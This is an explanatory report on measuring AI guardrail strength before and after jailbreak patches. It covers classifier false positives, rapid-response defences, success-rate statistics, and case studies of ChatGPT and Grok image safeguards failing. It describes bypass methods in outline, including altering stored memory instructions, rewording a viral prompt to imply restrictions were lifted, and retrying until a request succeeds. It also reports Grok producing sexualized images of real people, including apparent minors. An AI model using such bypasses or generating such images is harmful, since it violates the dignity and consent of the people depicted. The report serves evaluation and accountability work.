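The safety margin also affects users with harmless requests. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but almost any question about biology triggered them, including requests to explain a symptom or a laboratory result. An older model answered the blocked requests, so users lost less than they would have if the requests had been refused outright. A broad classifier also let Anthropic release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have.

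Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed its biology classifier in August 2026. Staff consulted experts, rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little from the change.

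Fable 5.1 followed in September, and MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see about 60% fewer false positives on cybersecurity. Anthropic was under commercial pressure to make such changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

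Raising the thresholds alone would have reduced false positives by weakening protection, but Anthropic's account suggests that the classifiers also became more accurate. The company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. For the August change, Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. It could show whether the change made jailbreaks easier by running the same red-teaming against the old and new classifiers and publishing both success rates.

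### Multiplying a few attacks into many

A company that expects some jailbreaks to succeed needs to block them and their variants quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a company could do this after seeing only one example of an attack. They assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it.

Peng and colleagues gave a language model one successful example of each of six known types of attack. The model summarised how each attack worked and then wrote similar prompts aimed at other forbidden requests, making 1,000 attempts for each type. The researchers mixed these prompts with harmless ones and used them to retrain a classifier that read users' requests. They then placed the classifier in front of three chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tested it with fresh attacks of the same types and with variants it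 had not seen. For example, if the original attack hid a request in one kind of code, the variant used a different code.

On average, retraining cut the success rate of the original attack types by 99.6% and that of the unseen variants by 93.6%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Most of the benefit came from the extra examples. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed attacks alone, about 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set. They also had a model write text patterns to match and block the attacks. These patterns worked well on the original types but lost much more of their effect on the variants than retraining did.

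These results count against the view that a patch stops only the prompts someone has reported. A good patch can also stop most variants of those prompts, at least in laboratory tests. But the researchers fixed the variants in advance, while a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until a version gets through. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patch works might design attacks around it.

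Companies have since adopted much of the approach. OpenAI has a rapid response team and continues automated red-teaming after launch. Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks, so customers, including businesses, give up some privacy for faster repairs.

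The evidence from live products is thinner than the laboratory evidence. OpenAI's reduction from 10% to zero and the 99% block rate of Anthropic's June patch each measure performance against the attack that prompted the fix, so they show survival at prompt level. Canesse and colleagues did test variants after repairs to small models, and found that a repair can generalise well and still make a model refuse many harmless requests. To show that rapid response works in practice, a company would have to patch a live system, let skilled attackers adapt to the patch, and report both the success rate of their variants and the change in false positives.

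### Protection for a few harms

The most serious objection to this case is that the heaviest protection covers only a few subjects. OpenAI's safety reasoner checks only conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Fable 5's new classifiers cover the same subjects, plus attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Protection against harassment, gore and sexual content depends more on refusal training and lighter checks. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of the model's responses, before the outer layers acted, and judged the rate low enough to go ahead.

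The companies can reply that they are putting protection where a failure could kill many people. A wide safety margin on every subject would also make a chatbot tiresome to use. The method is not limited to weapons. Sharma and colleagues built their second set of classifiers by writing a new constitution, and Anthropic says that the technique can be adapted to any topic. Now that the method takes so little computation, the main obstacle to wider use is drawing a line that does not block many innocent requests.

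That is a good reason to protect against weapons first, but the argument that misuse takes too much effort does not apply to every other harm. Someone who wants a sexualized picture of a classmate needs only one successful attempt. There is no long chain of steps in which to block the user, and banning the account afterwards does not remove the picture. Peng and colleagues themselves warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single output can do substantial harm. For such images, the chance that any one request succeeds matters more than how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

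## How the strength of a guardrail is measured before and after a fix

Testers mostly use five measures to assess a guardrail: the attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts, the chance of success within a given number of tries, the time to bypass (the hours of expert work needed to find a working jailbreak), the breadth of requests that a jailbreak unlocks, and the false positive rate. No single number describes a guardrail's strength against both a user who wants one forbidden picture and an attacker who needs months of help with a weapon. A patch can improve one measure and leave the others unchanged or worse.

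### One try and many tries

Testers usually measure a product's attack success rate by sending it a fixed set of forbidden requests disguised with known jailbreaks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds against each of 54 models. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

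At a 1% success rate, 100 independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, the 63% given earlier. More generally, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers have sometimes compared one attack's success rate after a single try with another's after many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published test in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the established one had only one. A prompt that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

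Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plainly worded forbidden requests, without a jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more varied. They got at least one forbidden answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is approximate, but repetition alone seems to account for much of that jailbreak's success.

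An average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A 1% success rate across 100 prompts could mean that every prompt works once in 100 tries, or that one prompt always works and the other 99 never do. If testers tried each prompt 100 times, about 63 prompts would succeed at least once in the first case, but only one in the second. A single prompt that always works is more useful to an attacker until the company learns about it, but is then easier to patch. Testers can distinguish the two cases only by repeating each prompt and publishing the results for each one.

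### Time, cost and breadth

Time to bypass accounts for attackers who adapt, because experts keep changing their approach until they find a jailbreak or run out of time. The result depends on who the experts are, what they already know and how much of the system they can see. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this measure, and Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks there, calls it "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). If the experts find no jailbreak in 40 hours, they have shown only that the time to bypass was more than 40 hours for them.

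FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures a guardrail's strength by how much money an attacker would have to spend to break it. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques, ran it against four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with it. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

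The cost of an automated attack is easier to compare before and after a patch than the time an expert needs, because a program can repeat the same search. But FAR.AI's cost figures leave out attacks that adapt to each refusal, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave. The figures therefore show whether a model meets a minimum standard, and a skilled attacker might spend much less. On some models, expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

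Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on the threshold testers set. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, a universal jailbreak had to work on all eight questions. A jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight (88%) would have met FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's. The threshold also affects the time and cost of finding a universal jailbreak, since attackers reach a lower one sooner.

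None of these measures counts false positives, so testers need to record them separately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. A combined score may help a customer choose a model, but it is less useful for judging a patch, because better blocking can offset a rise in false positives. The choice of harmless requests also matters. A test on ordinary traffic would have made Fable 5's blocking of biology questions look like a small problem.

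### What counts as a success

All these measures depend on a person or program deciding whether an answer was forbidden. The crudest method looks for refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. It therefore counts vague or useless answers as successes. It can also miss a successful attack when a model begins by refusing and then supplies the forbidden material.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Some count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, others require a serious attempt to respond, and others require the answer to achieve the harmful aim. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, give this as one reason why they could not reproduce some published success rates. They cite an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, that also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. Such an answer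 can still be wrong, so on technical subjects testers also need to check its accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity rating that would grade jailbreaks partly by the capability they give an attacker, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

Testers can't assume that a jailbroken model will give poor answers. A 2026 paper by Daniel Zhu and colleagues found that sophisticated jailbreaks barely reduced the abilities of leading models, according to Pulse Augur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*.

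Test prompts can make a guardrail look weaker than it is if they request content that the developer allows. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as examples of political requests forbidden by OpenAI. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the prompts, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The earlier study reported that jailbreaks succeeded on over 80% of the prompts in this category, but many of those successes may have been answers that OpenAI allowed.

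Large tests usually rely on another language model as the judge. If r is the true rate of forbidden answers, s is the share of them that the judge recognises and f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, the rate it reports will on average be:

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each produce forbidden answers half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly but makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured attack success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

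The same thing could happen with two versions of one product. If a patch changes how a model words its safe answers, the judge may make different mistakes before and after, which would change the measured rate even if the guardrail is no stronger. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a way of answering safely that two judges often mistook for compliance, although they seldom made this mistake with other models.

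### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose guardrails it tested. When jailbroken, the systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without guardrails.

In AISI's tests on biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI estimates that the second system took about 40 times as much work to break, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

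This is good evidence that companies can make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. AISI credits additional safety training, real-time monitoring and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. But it compared two unnamed systems, not one system before and after a patch, so we can't tell how much any single fix contributed. AISI also cautions that its measure of success in this comparison doesn't cover whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

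The improvement was very uneven across subjects and models. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even within a protected subject. Companies focus on a few subjects, and AISI points out that a subject with few legitimate uses is also easier to block without inconveniencing other users.

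Open-weight models are harder to protect because users run their own copies. A user can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. A summary published with Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI has looked at removing dangerous material from the training data instead. In October 2026 it reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

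More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). According to Davies, more capable models were slightly more resistant, but this trend was tiny compared with the 40-fold difference between the two systems. AISI concludes that a guardrail's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it.

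AISI has since tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but its publications list included no second edition of the report as of late November 2026. In February, AISI announced that automated search had found universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. If software does more of the searching, expert hours will be harder to compare over time, so testers will also need to record how much computing power and how many queries they used.

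AISI may also struggle to repeat its measurements on new models. It has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). OpenAI and Anthropic might stop sharing theirs, according to reports described by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*.

### What the MLCommons benchmark standardises

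MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to make attack success rates more comparable. Version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, starts with 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. Maple and colleagues sent every request to eight open-weight models, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreaks. They kept the settings and the grading rules the same, so the difference should show what the disguise added. They call it the Resilience Gap:

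Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate without attack − safe-answer rate under attack

Across all models and categories, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was largest in the categories where models most reliably refused plainly worded requests. Unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons capable of indiscriminate harm. Testing only plainly worded requests would have made these guardrails look much stronger than they were. However, the 1.56% figure is based on little evidence, just three unsafe answers out of 192.

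The rate of unsafe answers also depended on the type of disguise. Role-play and ready-made templates produced them 35.7% of the time, while methods that only encoded or slightly altered the text mostly did so 12% to 15% of the time. A company that patched against a mixture of attacks could therefore lower its average rate of unsafe answers by blocking only the weakest kinds, even if the strongest still worked.

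A guardrail can be weak even when the gap is small. For sexual content, the gap was negative because the unsafe rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67% under attack, yet models still answered more than one request in six. Three of the eight models also had negative overall gaps. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave disguised answers that the judge failed to decode. In version 0.5, by contrast, MLCommons found that none of 39 systems scored better for jailbreak resistance than for ordinary safety.

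The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for giving practical help. In most categories a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so a model can't pass by condemning a crime and then explaining how to commit it. General background knowledge scores only 1 for practical help, which filters out many useless answers that a search for refusal phrases would count as successful attacks.

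The judge still makes many mistakes. Maple and colleagues checked it against 859 answers that people had labelled, and it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It cannot have flagged that large a share of safe answers across the whole benchmark, because it would then have reported an overall unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the highest rate for any category was under 23%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most. Nobody can correct the published results without knowing the judge's error rates on the full benchmark, so small differences between models mean little.

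The benchmark also has a narrow scope. Each attack is a single text message, with no chance to adapt after a refusal. MLCommons left closed models out of this version, partly because their terms of service may prohibit such testing. The results are therefore of little use for judging commercial products with several layers of guardrails. MLCommons lets approved reviewers examine the attack prompts but otherwise keeps them private, so that developers cannot train their models to pass and attackers cannot copy the prompts.

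The average gap for text models fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop as evidence that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. A company that announces a lower attack success rate after a patch needs to show that only the patch changed between the two tests.

### An invented retest

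Suppose a company patches a jailbreak and then tests the product. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt, 50 tries | 20 successes | 0 successes |
| 20 reworded prompts, 10 tries each | 60 successes | 14 successes |
| The same request through another feature, 50 tries | 9 successes | 9 successes |
| 1,000 harmless requests on related subjects | 20 blocked | 50 blocked |

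The patch has plainly worked against the reported prompt, but 50 failures do not prove that the success rate is now zero. By the rule of three, if n independent tries all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Here that is 3/50, or 6%. At that rate, a user would have a better than even chance of success within 12 tries. The company would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

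The patch also helped against rewording, cutting the success rate from 30% to 7%. But if all 14 remaining successes came from three of the 20 reworded prompts, an attacker who tried new wordings one after another would probably find one that worked within the first five. The 200 tries are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only 20 wordings. Even if every try had failed, by the rule of three, up to about 15% of new wordings could still work.

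The other feature is as vulnerable as before, and false positives have risen from 2% to 5%. The guardrail has survived at the prompt level but not at the output level.

### Designing a fair before-and-after test

A fair test starts with a written definition of forbidden output and a fixed number of tries, so that nobody can change either one after seeing the results. The company keeps a copy of the unpatched product and runs both versions with the same settings. If it also updates the model during the test, nobody can tell whether the patch caused the difference in results.

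Testers then run the four kinds of test in the table on both versions. People who did not work on the patch should write the reworded prompts, and the company should not see these prompts until the patch is final. In its guidance for version 0.7 of the benchmark, MLCommons recommends making several variants of each type of attack and recording how testers chose them. Testers should hold some variants back for later, because a company can train on any prompt it has seen.

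Testers need about 435 independent tries on each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 10% to 5%. Most of these tries should use different wordings, because repeating a few prompts many times does not produce independent tries. Testers should report the success rate for one try and for many tries, with margins of error.

To measure how quickly an attacker would get round the patch, which fixed prompts cannot show, testers can randomly assign skilled attackers to the old or new version and give both groups the same hours, tools and information. Each attacker works on only one version, because what they learned from the first would help them with the second. Testers keep attackers who find nothing in the results and record them as needing more than the time allowed. If the typical time to get past the guardrail rose from two hours to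 three, the patch would have done little more than block the reported prompt. A rise from two hours to 40, with most new wordings failing and few extra false positives, would be strong evidence that the patch had generalised.

The graders should not know which version produced an answer. If a model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades for each version and publish its error rate for each. The company can repeat part of the test with the outer guardrails switched off, to see whether the model itself has changed or only the checks around it. When the company replaces the model, testers can run the prompts they held back to see whether the fix has survived.

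## What happened after fixes to image generators

The public evidence on image generators falls well short of such a test. It comes mostly from journalists and researchers who try a product again after the company announces a fix. They have no unpatched copy for comparison, and they often don't say how many attempts they made. Their reports can still show that the product still produced forbidden images after the fix, and sometimes which kind of protection failed.

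An early fix to Microsoft's image tools blocked specific phrases but did not prevent the kind of output they had produced. In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned that he had found a way round the guardrails of DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind the tools. Both companies said that his technique did not get past their safety filters. In January 2024 sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images) of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and the news site 404 Media linked them to a group that used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. Microsoft then tightened the product. In March Jones took his concerns to the US Federal Trade Commission, and Microsoft blocked several phrases that had produced objectionable pictures. CNBC found that the tool still drew bloody scenes in response to other everyday phrases.

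### ChatGPT and sexualized images of real people

On January 1, 2026, Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualized images of invented and real people. The attack altered the instructions that ChatGPT stores about a user and reads at the start of a chat. According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (2026), the filter on finished pictures stopped some images, but others got past it after enough attempts. The researchers needed only an ordinary subscription. They say the method worked for public figures, though they did not publish those pictures.

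Mindgard reported its findings to OpenAI on January 28 and published them on February 19. By then OpenAI had replied that it had introduced a fix and that "it should no longer be possible to generate these types of images". In a statement for publication, a spokesperson thanked the researchers and said the company had moved quickly to fix "a bug". The earlier reply was the broader claim, because it covered every way a user might try to generate such images, while fixing a bug blocks only one.

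In June Mindgard showed the BBC that it could still make nude deepfakes of real people by another method, even though OpenAI had said the problem was solved. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) summarises the BBC's report. The protection had therefore failed at output level. This doesn't show the January method still worked, and OpenAI may well have fixed the bug it described. To find out whether protection against variants had failed too, someone would have to compare the two methods. OpenAI could do this privately and report the answer in general terms, without helping attackers.

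### ChatGPT and the viral prompt

The second ChatGPT case involved a different fault, which took much less skill to exploit. In early May Mindgard examined a prompt that people were sharing online because it made ChatGPT draw uncanny pictures. After the researchers changed a word or two, ChatGPT drew scenes of torture, mutilation and sexual abuse. The altered prompt suggested that restrictions no longer applied, but it did not ask for any of those subjects. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor at Lancaster University, told the BBC that this worried him most.

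The BBC reported that Mindgard told OpenAI about the fault and received an automated reply. The prompt then seemed to stop working, which suggested that OpenAI had blocked it, and OpenAI added further safeguards after the BBC contacted it. Slightly reworded versions of the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. On July 14, Mindgard was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

The fix failed against a variant of the original prompt. It may still have blocked the original wording, since the researchers had to alter the prompt to get past it. OpenAI told the BBC that it combines automated filters with human oversight. Its terms forbid erotica and extreme gore, so the new pictures broke its rules.

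OpenAI published encouraging test results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, weeks before the failure. The failure is consistent with those results, because one prompt that often gets past the guardrails hardly changes an average across thousands of prompts.

The wording of Mindgard's prompt may also have made one of the checks less useful. When a prompt names no forbidden subject, the check on the prompt has little to detect, so blocking the image depends mostly on the check on the finished picture. In those tests, OpenAI found that this second check alone missed 13% of forbidden images in standard mode and 23% in thinking mode. At the standard-mode rate, if misses were independent, a user whose prompt led the model to draw six forbidden images would have a better than even chance of seeing at least one. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which checks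 Mindgard's prompt got past.

Mindgard's evidence also has gaps. It showed that forbidden images still got through, and the BBC reviewed examples made with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*. But Mindgard's post does not say how many rewordings the researchers tried or how many worked. If one in three worked, OpenAI's fix had achieved little, but if one in 300 did, it had made the attack much harder. The counts also matter because Mindgard has a commercial interest in publicising failures.

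### Grok's restrictions and what they covered

In late December 2025 Grok had few guardrails to bypass. Users of X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok's public account, in plain words, to undress the person in it. Grok then posted the result publicly. xAI had deliberately made Grok more permissive than its rivals. Musk said it was meant to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, but the people in these photographs were real.

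In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, put the number of sexualized images at over three million, using a broader definition that included men, children and any picture of a person in swimwear.

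The same group estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. It found 101 of them in a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the number up. Sampling variation alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction. Later writers have sometimes treated the figure as a minimum.

Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) points out that X promised strong action against illegal content on January 3 but left the feature on. Restrictions followed over the next 11 days. The table lists them alongside what Conger and colleagues found in the week after the last one.

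| Part of Grok | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Public account on X | From January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), only paying users could create images | The number of images fell sharply |
| Public account on X | From January 14, nobody could edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
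| Public account and the version of Grok inside X | From January 14, nobody could generate real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal | X did not specify the places |
| Grok's own app and website | None of these restrictions applied | Users could still generate sexual content in private |

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the January 14 statement at length, and the statement's wording explains much of this pattern. It named the Grok account and Grok in X, and it gave bikinis as its example of revealing clothing. On the public account, the fix mostly worked at prompt level. The leotard edits were a failure at variant level if xAI meant to stop sexualized edits in general, although xAI could argue that a one-piece swimsuit is not revealing. The private app was a clear failure at output level, because users could get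 a forbidden kind of picture by opening a different part of the product.

### Two samples from AI Forensics

AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates technology platforms, published the most quoted figure about Grok in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1. A Google vision model detected people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images, and someone who appeared to be 18 or younger in about 2%. A manual check of 100 images matched the model's results.

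All of these images date from before the restrictions, but news stories about the restrictions quoted the figure, and some accounts have presented it as evidence that the fix failed. A reader could easily make that mistake because Kapoor's article, published the day after X's announcement, gives the finding without the collection dates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, also of 20,000 images, covers December 29 to January 8, so it can't show the effect of the January 14 changes either.

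Bouchaud's report contains evidence about consent. Among replies on X that mentioned Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post. The figure covers all requests to Grok, including ordinary questions, but it suggests that most people asking for edits were using somebody else's picture.

In a second measurement, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14. The measurement ended on the day X announced its main restrictions, so they can explain the fall only if X had begun applying them before the announcement. The earlier limit to paying users probably contributed.

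The share of posted images is also a poor measure of how well a guardrail works. It would fall if Grok refused more requests, but also if users lost interest or those who wanted such pictures moved to the app. To separate these explanations, xAI would have to publish how many such requests Grok received and carried out each day.

Some users may well have moved to Grok's website and app. AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that these would produce much more explicit material than Grok's X account, including full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding new examples that appeared to show minors, which it passed to the French authorities. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported on a separate analysis from mid-January in which an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content depicted nudity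 or sexual activity. That analysis measured what people had made with Grok, not how likely a forbidden request was to succeed.

### The Reuters tests

Reuters came closest to measuring that chance. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and made up stories in which the subject had not consented. They used no jailbreak. If anything, the stories should have made refusal more likely because they described the harm.

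*Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Reuters investigation, reports that Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. After Reuters asked xAI for comment, the reporters tried another 43 prompts on January 27 and 28, and Grok complied with 29 of them.

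The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the samples are too small to establish that xAI had improved the guardrail between the rounds. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 70% to 90% in the first round and from 53% to 80% in the second. These ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the prompts were independent, but the reporters sometimes followed one request with a more extreme one about the same person. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything and repeatedly sent Reuters the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

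The result shows much more clearly whether the protection covered all of Grok. Even the bottom of the second range would mean that more than half of such requests succeeded two weeks after the announcement. Reuters agreed that the public X account no longer produced as many images, so the failure was again at the output level. xAI had reduced what strangers could see on X, but a user could still make a humiliating picture in the chatbot and share it elsewhere.

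Grok's 24 failures to comply are also weak evidence about its guardrails. Only seven included a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases, Grok gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew a different person, and the reporters could not always tell why. Some of these may have been technical faults unrelated to safety. A test that counted every missing picture as a refusal would have overstated Grok's safety.

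### The ChatGPT technique on Grok

Mindgard found on June 11 that the altered viral prompt also worked on Grok. It told xAI the next day and had received only an automated response when it published the finding on July 14. Garraghan told Axios that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of a real person. Mindgard published no examples of such deepfakes, so his claim remains a prediction.

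Grok repeatedly refused Axios's own attempts. Neither Mindgard nor Axios gave a success rate, and both results would be compatible with a fairly high one. For example, if Axios had made ten attempts, ten refusals would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. Grok's maker, which Axios calls SpaceXAI after its merger with Musk's rocket company, did not respond to a request for comment.

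OpenAI's work on the prompt did nothing for Grok's users, because each company has to block a shared technique separately. The fault had been known for about a month when Mindgard tested Grok. No fix for Grok had been announced, so this case doesn't show that a patch to Grok failed.

Images can also stay online after a generator is fixed. Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, months after xAI's promise. These images may have been made before the restrictions began, so they don't necessarily show that the restrictions failed, although some commentators took them as a sign of that. Removing old images is a separate task from blocking new ones, and it may matter more to the people pictured.

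### What regulators and courts have done

Governments moved quickly at first. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, announced an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened one on January 14. Attorneys general in 35 US states demanded that xAI stop Grok from producing sexually abusive deepfakes. The European Commission, which had said it would "carefully assess" X's changes, announced its own investigation on January 26.

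The investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom was still giving updates on its Grok case in October, in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). In July, Axios mentioned an ongoing lawsuit alleging that Grok had created sexual abuse images of children.

The Commission's case concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that these existing duties should have helped prevent the scandal. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only to enforce the ones it had. The case for enforcement is strong because the first harmful requests were so simple that any serious risk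 assessment should have included them. A specific ban still has the advantage that a regulator can test whether a tool undresses people more easily than it can judge whether a company took enough care.

A guardrail can fail without anyone breaking the law. The Reuters reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which the US Take It Down Act and similar state laws may cover. Many of the pictures they got may fall outside those laws, even though X had said its account would no longer make such pictures. In Britain, by contrast, people who create nonconsensual sexualized images can face prosecution. James Broomhall, a lawyer at Grosvenor Law, told Reuters that xAI could face significant fines if it had not properly policed its tools, and possibly criminal liability if someone proved it had deliberately set Grok up to make such images.

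X's restrictions also depended on each country's laws, which makes them harder to test. A reporter in a country where X blocks these pictures might conclude that the fix works, even though people elsewhere can still get them immediately. Anyone testing such a restriction has to do so from several countries and name them.

Regulators could resolve several of the disputes above because they can demand internal records. The most useful would be daily counts of requests, refusals and completed images for each part of Grok, from mid-December to the end of February. These would show how much of the fall on X came from the guardrail, how much came from the restriction to paying users, and how many people switched to the app.

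### Why failed fixes get more attention

The published cases overstate how often fixes fail, perhaps by a great deal, because journalists have much more reason to report that a company's promise has failed than that a product still refuses what it refused last month. Researchers who sell security testing have a similar incentive.

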